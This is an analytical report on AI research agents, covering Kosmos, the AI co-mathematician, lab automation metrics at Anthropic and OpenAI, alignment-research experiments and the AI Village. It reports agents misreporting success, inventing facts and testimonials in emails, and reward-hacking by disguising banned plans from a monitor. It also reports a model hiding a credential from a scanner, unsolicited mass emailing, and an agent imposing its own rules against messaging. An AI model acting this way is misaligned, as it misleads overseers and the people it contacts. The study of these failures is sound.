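| Synthesis | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. But chance alone would make them this much less accurate than the other statements less than 2% of the time.

Compounding errors could explain much of this, because a synthesis statement interprets several results together and inherits their errors. Suppose a statement depends on two data analyses and one claim from the literature, and is right only if all three are. If the reasoning were perfect and the errors independent, it would be right 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821 = 60% of the time, very close to what the scientists found. The match may be a coincidence, since real conclusions depend on varying numbers of results and can be right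 even if one of those results is wrong.

Mitchener and colleagues give a different reason. They think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Independent evaluators also found that it made excessively strong claims. More reliable analyses would reduce inherited errors, but would not stop Kosmos from overinterpreting a correct result.

One of the seven discoveries in the Kosmos paper seems to involve such overreading. Kosmos was studying a genetic variant associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. Using several databases, it checked whether any of 12 proteins that switch genes on and off controlled nearby genes. One protein, ATF3, passed the usual significance threshold with a p-value of 0.042, based on two genes out of five. Kosmos then included ATF3 in its explanation of how the variant protects people. If nobody corrected that p-value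 for the number of proteins tested, chance would often produce such a result, since 12 independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false positive 46% of the time. The scientists' follow-up supported a role for one of the nearby genes, but the evidence they cite doesn't concern ATF3.

Other results held up better. Given unpublished data on the brains of cooled mice, Kosmos identified the same main chemical pathway as the researchers who had collected the data, with almost identical measurements. It also proposed a new explanation for why certain brain cells are vulnerable in old age, and the pattern behind it reappeared, more weakly, in another group's data. These checks were further analyses of existing data, so a laboratory experiment would have to show whether the proposed mechanism causes the damage.

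### From the AI Scientist to the AI co-mathematician

The Japanese company Sakana AI released an earlier system, The AI Scientist, in 2024 to try to automate the whole research process. It forms a hypothesis, runs computational experiments, and writes and reviews a manuscript. It is limited to machine learning, where experiments are programs. Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart evaluated it independently and found that five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Its shallow literature searches also led it to present established ideas as new.

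*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) claims "workshop-level" discovery in its subtitle. Sakana had submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. This was a modest milestone, since workshops accept papers more readily than the main conference and the other two manuscripts fell short. Reviewers also seldom rerun experiments, so their approval is weaker evidence than the binding tests in Pak's laboratory. AI companies have since built much stronger research agents for their own use.

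Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, gives the mathematician a larger role. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a project coordinator that agrees on goals with the user and assigns each goal to a workstream. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can call on agents for literature searches, code and proofs. They share files and exchange messages. A coding agent can't mark its work as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts it, and all of a report's reviewers must approve it. If a workstream gets stuck, the project coordinator asks the user for help and keeps a record of the failed attempt.

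The mathematician Marc Lackenby used it to settle an open question about groups, a basic kind of algebraic structure. One can describe a group by a list of rules, and the question was whether every finite group has a list from which removing any rule would make the group infinite. The answer is yes. The agents worked on a proof and a disproof at the same time. One workstream was collecting examples when a reviewer agent spotted a way to prove the statement. A reviewer found a gap in the resulting proof. Lackenby read the criticism, realised he knew how to fill the gap, and later generalised the result.

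Some other users found the system less helpful. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, it solved 23 out of 48 (48%), while the underlying Gemini 3.1 Pro model scored 19%. Unlike most systems tested there, the team of agents had no token limit, so some of the gain probably came from using more tokens. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke the record in September, scoring 97.6% on a corrected set of problems.

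### False findings that look right

The AI co-mathematician also shows how checking by agents can go wrong. When an agent can't repair a flawed argument, repeated revision sometimes leaves the flaw in place but makes the reviewers miss it. Zheng and colleagues call this relatively rare. Each new version gives the flaw another chance to pass. If reviewers miss a flaw 10% of the time and an agent submits ten flawed versions, each with an independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Reviewers that remember earlier rounds should do better, but the agent also learns from their criticism what they object to.

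Sometimes the agents never agree, and they keep revising and rejecting work until their reasoning degenerates into fabrication. Users call this a "death spiral". It is safer than approving a flawed proof, because an unfinished workstream carries a visible warning and an approved proof doesn't.

Someone then has to check the output. Zheng and colleagues estimate that an expert needs days to verify a 20-page proof that an agent can write in minutes. Kosmos has the same problem. Each run produces three or four reports with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in total. At 79.4% accuracy, 15 to 20 of those would be wrong, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated way to tell which. The citations make each claim easier to trace, but an expert still has to judge whether the cited analysis supports it.

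There is good evidence that these systems produce convincing errors faster than experts can find them. The larger fear, raised by Zheng and colleagues, is that such work will fill the scientific literature with shallow or subtly wrong papers. Gottweis and colleagues worry that careless use could worsen science's existing problems with results that nobody can reproduce. Both are predictions, and much depends on whether scientists publish the output directly or, like Lackenby, treat it as a draft to scrutinize. Even a failed idea can save time. Another early user of the AI co-mathematician said it had shown him a dead end that he could easily have spent a week on.

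### Who gets the credit

Lackenby's proof also shows how hard it can be to divide credit. Agents found the strategy and the gap, and he filled the gap and extended the result. The Virtual Lab's agents produced nearly all the discussion, but people defined the problem and established which designs worked. The law firm Foley asks when a system like this stops being a tool and becomes the inventor, and thinks patent law will need a clearer idea of what counts as a significant contribution. None of these projects had to settle that question in court.

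A more immediate problem is crediting the people whose work the agents used or missed. Kosmos based its account of ageing brain cells on data that other researchers had already collected and analysed. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can overlook earlier work behind a paywall and present a known idea as new. In the bacterial case, the Imperial group could use its unpublished experiments to prove that it had the idea first. A group without such records would find it harder to show which ideas came from its members and which from the agents.

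Good records help with this. The Virtual Lab keeps transcripts of its meetings, and the AI co-mathematician adds margin notes that can record, for example, that a method came from the user. These records show who made a contribution, though not how much it was worth.

### When agents can run experiments

A wrong hypothesis can waste time, and if agents can order materials or operate laboratory equipment, it can also cause an accident. Someone with bad intentions could use the same access to make something dangerous. People ran the laboratory work in the Co-Scientist and Virtual Lab projects, and Kosmos only analysed data, so their results provide no evidence of agents carrying out a dangerous experiment or that agents could run a laboratory safely.

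Gottweis and colleagues hope eventually to link Co-Scientist to automated laboratories, so that it could propose an experiment, have it run and learn from the result without waiting for a person. Kim, Kwon and colleagues suggest extending the Virtual Lab to the design of animal experiments. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* already classes a different, older chemistry system, named Coscientist, with self-driving laboratories. The equipment therefore already exists, but harm from a research team of agents using it remains hypothetical.

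Co-Scientist checks its hypotheses for safety, starting with a quick review by a Reflection agent. Like any check in which one model grades another, this can miss mistakes, and some mistakes in a laboratory are irreversible. Human approval before each new kind of experiment would be a stronger safeguard, and it need not be slow. In the leukaemia study, experts spent about three hours reviewing Co-Scientist's proposals and choosing which to test, and the cells then needed three or four days of exposure to the drugs.

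## AI companies' own research agents

Most experiments in AI research are programs, so agents can run them without a laboratory, which makes the field easier to automate than biology. The companies that build the leading models now use agents for much of their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published measurements of how much of the work their agents do. Both companies are tracking their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor with little or no human help.

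### How Anthropic measures automation

According to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" corresponds to AL4 on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

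An agent may lead a task without having chosen it. Anthropic's 26% covers work that a person has usually already decided is worth doing. At AL5, the AI would itself identify a problem, decide what work the problem requires, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges that it used its own models to rate how much Claude contributes. The ratings could be biased, since Anthropic also sells Claude. A modest bias could not explain a rise from 1% to 26%, but the cut-off between levels can exaggerate a trend. If many similar tasks fall just short of AL4, a small improvement in the model moves them all to AL4 at once.

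Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor figures like these with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. Anthropic rated its August figures before any such evaluators had checked them.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it describes as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

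The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that finished one in ten three-day tasks would arguably meet it. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose from January to July, but that the agents still needed a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks. Over the six months to July, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

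OpenAI used another AI agent to classify which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents do worse on work that is hard to judge, the published success rates are too high. OpenAI also set the goal, wrote its definition and decided that the company had met it.

The company's other main figure, how long its agents run, is easier to measure but harder to interpret. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. This is right, because an agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

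A newer study of Anthropic has the same difficulty. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, interactive agents logged six hours for every employee hour. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the same study found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include that waiting, agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

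Both companies have a commercial interest in impressive figures, but they also have the only data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Two experiments have published methods, so outsiders can at least examine what the agents can do.

### Automated researchers on ten alignment failures

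Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could do a well-defined part of this research. Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic, so this study isn't independent either, but they released their code and benchmarks.

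The agents' job was post-training, or training an existing model further to change its behaviour. They worked on ten failures one at a time, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five research agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, a research agent read the survey and a leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the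 agent posted the result to a forum that the other four could read.

Each benchmark score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If the original model scored b, the trained model scored s and a perfect score was 1, this share was (s − b)/(1 − b). A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which rewards balanced progress. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, and making no improvement on just one of them gives zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

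On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Having several benchmarks was essential. When agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes), their method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%.

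Even when agents work against several benchmarks, higher scores may reflect real improvement only up to a point. Chen and colleagues audited four of the deception methods in simulated conversations, scoring the trained models so that lower was safer. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one in the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The audit showed no benefit from moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top, though four methods are too few to establish that improvement stops there.

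### The comparison with 28 people

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours before they passed the human idea. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

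The agents had a large advantage, however, because they could see results and try again, while the researchers had to submit a plan without running it. Agents also tried roughly 150 scored methods per failure, and picking the highest of that many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, but a single trial run might have revealed a fault that the researcher could easily fix. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison, and propose that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

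Another of their tests gives better evidence on whether agents need human direction. They compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. The agents in both groups had read the same human-written literature, so human ideas may still have mattered, but the agents didn't need an experienced researcher to choose among those ideas.

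These results apply to problems with good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to research where success is hard to judge, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks.

### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on that harder kind of research. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike the data it started with.

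The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had done well on alignment failures. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, web access and additional processors for experiments, and could start subagents. A subagent and three outside AI services could review drafts.

| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
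| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents wrote good literature reviews, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. They then tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them after weak results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that signals inside the model could not help. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

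AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance over 15 rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, where a researcher with several days left might have started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to reject them without review.

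The agents did much better at the engineering, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the orchestrator, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, although one agent saved an access token in its code repository.

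They repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, Codex, to check whether the first harness had caused the poor results. This agent found a better, real-world dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced underpowered experiments and no original contribution.

The graders co-authored the evaluation, knew that agents had written the papers, and had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The scores could therefore be somewhat harsh, but bias can't explain a broken page limit or an exploration phase that ended 37 hours early. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

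### What an agent can pass on to its successor

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

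Agents already do some of this work outside experiments. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to post-train a smaller model called Luna, which saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page system card, a document about the model's capabilities and safety, doesn't mention this help.

An agent that shapes its successor can pass on its errors. Sonnet 5's training data might have fixed all ten failures but made an eleventh worse, and an audit of the ten would not have revealed it. The successor could then design tests for the next model that miss the same failure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to matter. These failures, they warn, could become dangerous in a more capable successor.

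Reward hacking can also introduce faults. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. One agent reasoned that it could defend such a plan "as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording. None of these methods became a reported result, and only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

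Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cheating and also ran the research agents. If it missed one case in five, about ten more went unnoticed, probably the best disguised ones. If a method chosen because of cheating were used in real post-training, the successor model could learn to pass tests without behaving any better.

An agent with aims of its own could deliberately sabotage research by weakening a safety test or adding training data that gives its successor the same aims. Neither experiment found sabotage. But Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate of successful cheating is little reassurance about an agent that does try. OpenAI's long-running model had already disguised a credential to get past a scanner, though it did so to complete its task rather than to undermine OpenAI's research.

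### More work than people can check

Human review becomes less practical as the agents multiply. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious.

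This means people see one flagged transcript in 2,000. The low blocking rate is good news if the monitor catches nearly everything, but a monitor that misses most harmful actions would also have a low blocking rate. To tell the two apart, people would have to check a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed.

Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Instead, employees build tools to keep track of the agents. Business Today reports that sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that engineers were committing about five times as much code as six months earlier.

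Safety research could also fall behind capability research, even if agents speed it up. The ten alignment failures suited agents because each attempt took only half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only during days of agentic work, so each test would take far longer. Capability research would still get quick feedback. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training frontier models, so this share understates the effort.

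Restricting one model does not necessarily slow the research. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its most capable model, because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down and wants mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

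### Has a feedback loop started?

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. The argument for a loop is that better models do more of the research, so the next model arrives sooner and does still more. The index's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months supports the first half of this argument. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no sign of the trend flattening.

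The work that agents don't speed up limits how much faster the next model arrives. By Amdahl's law, if agents do a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If agents did 26% of the work in no time at all, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If they did 90% of it three times as fast, it would be 2.5 times as fast. These figures are illustrations, since a share of tasks is not a share of time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

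The loop sustains itself only if each new model speeds up research by a larger factor than the work needed for the next advance grows. Suppose each new model makes research k times as fast, while the next advance of the same size takes d times as much work because the easier ideas are gone. Each advance then takes d/k times as long as the one before. With k = 1.5 and d = 1.3, an advance that took 12 months is followed by one that takes 10.4 months and another that takes 9. With d = 1.8, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows even though each model does research faster than the last. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's agent-workdays measure how much agents do, and neither provides an estimate of k or d.

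The two experiments suggest that agents would raise k mainly for some kinds of research. Kirgis and colleagues describe a report from the Elasticity Institute (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) that considers what happens if narrow AI capabilities speed up but broad ones do not. People would then remain the bottleneck in choosing problems and recognising dead ends. OpenAI's data fit this, since high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. OpenAI also names computing power as a limit, because agents that propose more experiments need more processors to run them.

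The main uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on open-ended judgment, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know. Chen and colleagues' agents did well at trying many methods against a clear score without human direction. If most improvements come from that kind of work, agents that can't write a good conference paper could still speed up development a great deal. So far, there is good evidence that agents speed up parts of the work on their successors, but little evidence that the process sustains itself. A better test would be to track how long a company takes to make a fixed improvement with a fixed amount of computing power. If that time kept shrinking from one model to the next, Amodei's case would be much stronger.

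## The AI Village: agents with email, a browser and a group chat

AI Digest, a project of the British non-profit Sage, has run the AI Village since April 2025. It gives models from competing companies a computer each, a shared group chat and a goal such as raising money for charity, then lets them work for days or weeks. Anyone can watch them on the web. By contrast, few outsiders see OpenAI's and Anthropic's own research agents at work, and the two companies report on them mostly in summary figures.

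### How the Village works

Before each action, such as a click or a chat message, an agent reads its own notes and the latest chat messages. According to *How the AI Village works* by Binksmith, Sage's director, the software prompts the agent after every 40 actions to write down what it wants to remember, then starts it afresh with those notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so a mistake in them can persist for weeks.

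Each agent has a Google account with email and shared documents, and a GitHub account for code. It can visit any website and install any program. The organisers usually set a new goal on Monday and send one to four more messages during the week.

The Village began with four agents running for two hours each weekday. By 2026 it had 27 running for eight hours a day, Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The organisers add new leading models as companies release them and rarely remove old ones. They retired xAI's Grok 4 because it could not operate the tools, and OpenAI's o3 after it had spread invented information for months.

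In the first few months, spectators could post in the chat. They helped agents that were stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes tricked them. The organisers closed the chat to spectators in mid-2025, once newer models could keep going without help. The 11 agents in a side Village still talk to people. The results of five goals from 2025 come from AI Digest's timeline and from *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* by Tekofsky, one of the organisers.

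| Goal | Could spectators post? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | Yes | $1,984 |
| Celebrate a story with 100 people | Yes | 23 people came |
| Sell merchandise | Part of the time | About $200 in sales |
| Run an experiment on human participants | No | 39 of the 126 responses needed, and no experimental condition |
| Attract readers on Substack | No | 98 subscribers for the most popular agent |

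### An event in Dolores Park

In May 2025 the organisers let the agents choose their own goal, and the agents wanted to write an interactive story. After the organisers hinted that this was not very ambitious, the agents added a suggestion from Twitter and set out to celebrate the story with 100 people in person.

The agents searched for a venue until about day 20, when the organisers asked them to stop and pick a park. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a sign-up form and advertised the event on Twitter. o3 then told Sonnet to look up a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* recounts that all four agents spent the next four days looking for the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Looking for the list took more than eight of the roughly 48 hours the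 Village ran during this goal.

On 18 June, 23 people came to the event, read the story and voted on how it should continue, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*. Although turnout was less than a quarter of the intended size, the event was a success because agents had used email, web forms and a Twitter account to bring people to a park. But humans had ended the venue search and gave advice in the chat throughout, so the event doesn't show that the agents could have managed it alone.

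### A refusal that became an endorsement

In October 2025, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that helps people check which benefits they might be eligible for. Four Claude agents, including Opus 4.1, wrote to charities to promote the tool. One charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives turned the tool down, one writing to Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

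Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and called this "social proof". The agents saved this claim in their notes for use in later emails and exaggerated it as they repeated it. Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. In another email, an agent claimed that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* found that Opus 4.1's notes still recorded the refusal alongside Sonnet's version.

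The false claim spread partly because the agents built on one another's summaries without going back to Heifer's emails. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same agents also made things up a few weeks later when they promoted a puzzle game to journalists. Nobody had misread a reply this time, but most of the agents began to invent facts, including testimonials from teachers, after five to ten emails. All seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were truthful.

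The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for the two goals, most of which contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. This limited the harm only by accident, and better models would probably have found the right addresses.

### Unwanted kindness

On 22 December 2025, Binksmith asked the agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) summarizes what happened each day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which may contain errors.

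Several agents decided to send thank-you emails to software developers and teachers. They checked that each email had gone out, but Binksmith had asked for a different kind of confirmation. By Christmas Day, Claude Haiku 4.5 had counted 157 acts. Claude Opus 4.5 had found a way to get developers' email addresses from GitHub even when their profiles hid them. The agents had received one warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs.

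Complaints followed. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known developer, told Opus 4.5 to inform the whole Village that spamming people was not a kindness. Rob Pike, who helped create the language Go, responded furiously in public, and Willison traced the email Pike had received to the Village. According to Gizmodo, Binksmith acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the experiment as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

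On 26 December, Binksmith barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first, and soon extended the ban to comments and code contributions on GitHub. The agents stopped and spent the rest of the day writing a guide to kindness that respects consent and building a web form where people could ask for help.

### Why unsolicited contact is a harm

An agent can write an email with almost no effort, but the recipient has to read it and decide whether it is genuine. False messages can also harm third parties, as when the agents used Heifer's name to vouch for a tool Heifer had rejected. One thank-you email does very little harm, so a check on each action separately would probably let it through. But if 27 agents each sent 30 emails a day, about as many as Haiku sent on one day of the campaign, strangers would receive 810 a day. The operator might not notice anything wrong until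 someone complained.

The organisers have since relaxed the ban. Before contacting a person or posting on a site meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the text for approval, though it can still reply freely to people who write first. The organisers approve only messages that offer substantial value to the recipient, because agents had often overestimated that value or ignored it. The rule is sensible, but like Lemkin's code freeze on Replit, it is only an instruction. The agents keep their email accounts, so nothing technical stops them from sending a message that was refused.

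Agents tried to contact people before the Village existed. In 2024 Microsoft tested Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an orchestrator, on tasks that involved websites and files. Without being asked, some of the agents tried to get help from people by posting on social media and emailing textbook authors. They failed because they lacked the accounts or because observers stopped them. The Village's agents had working accounts, so their messages arrived. Agents can also pressure the people they contact, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in the case of a software maintainer.

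### False success and repeated work

Agents often reported success they had not achieved. Claude Opus 4 said it had completed more than 50 tests of its abilities but had done only a fraction. Opus 4.1 said it was winning at Mahjong when it had not matched a single pair of tiles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported sending promotional emails and setting up pages for its online shop, until a fan wrote to say that none of this had happened.

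Tekofsky and her colleagues searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. They found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. This count is a poor measure of how often the agents misled people, because it would exclude cases like the emails about Heifer, where the agents' reasoning contained no stated intention to deceive.

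The agents also repeated one another's work and their own. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 both approached Heifer about the same tool. Kozobarich describes agents writing onboarding guides but never pointing newcomers to them, and recording lessons only to relearn them months later. They can search the Village's whole history but seldom do. After two weeks of planning and recruitment for the experiment on human participants, it emerged that the agents had never built in the difference they meant to test.

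### What changed in 2026

Some of the simplest failures became rarer with newer models. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets or invented resources, as o3 regularly had. In February 2026 the agents had to get a park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that they attracted 13 volunteers and corrected wrong addresses that would have sent people to another park. In 2025 the agents had rarely caught such errors before they affected outsiders. An organiser later confirmed that the clean-ups had taken place.

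More capable agents raised $510 in a second charity fundraiser, about a quarter of the first one's total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, mainly blames a loss of public interest, since people watching the Village had given most of the money the first time. The agents produced several websites, a quiz and a video, but did most of their promotion on sites for other AI agents. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The Village's rules restrict contact with people but not with outside agents, so they did not prevent this.

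Agents could still persuade one another to doubt true information. In one game, they built a video game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the code. Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped log of the message, but other agents began to doubt the evidence, and the one that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. The agents also voted out another agent after a technical fault, and let the vote stand even after an organiser explained the fault the next day.

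Newer agents also vary more in how they respond to one another. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, which the organisers published in August 2026, describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing to help DeepSeek-V3.2 impose a made-up performance measure on another agent. GPT-5.5 cheated at Wordle. Unlike the agents that sent the Christmas emails, the GPT-5.6 agents were extremely reluctant to send messages. One of them, Luna, filled its notes with its own rules against messaging anyone, even though its goal was to contact other agents.

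The agents' dealings with outsiders kept going wrong in new ways. That August, users of the prediction site Manifold Markets wrote to Opus 4.5 with options for Opus 4.6 to repay a loan. Agents misread the messages, according to floomf2653's *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*. The loan was in play money, but an agent with a real payment account could get into the same kind of dispute.

### What a public demonstration can show

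Tekofsky calls the Village's episodes existence proofs. The event in the park shows that agents can organise one, and the Heifer emails show that a false claim can spread through a group and reach outsiders. Neither shows how often this happens. The Village runs only one copy of each model, with one accumulated set of notes, so a habit may come from the notes rather than the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, kept recording its own misclicks as software faults and then expected more faults. A fresh copy might have behaved differently.

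The organisers also affect the results by choosing the goals, removing disruptive agents and stepping in when a group is badly stuck, as they did with the venue search. Spectators have been the agents' donors, customers and readers, so the sums raised partly measure how interesting people found the project.

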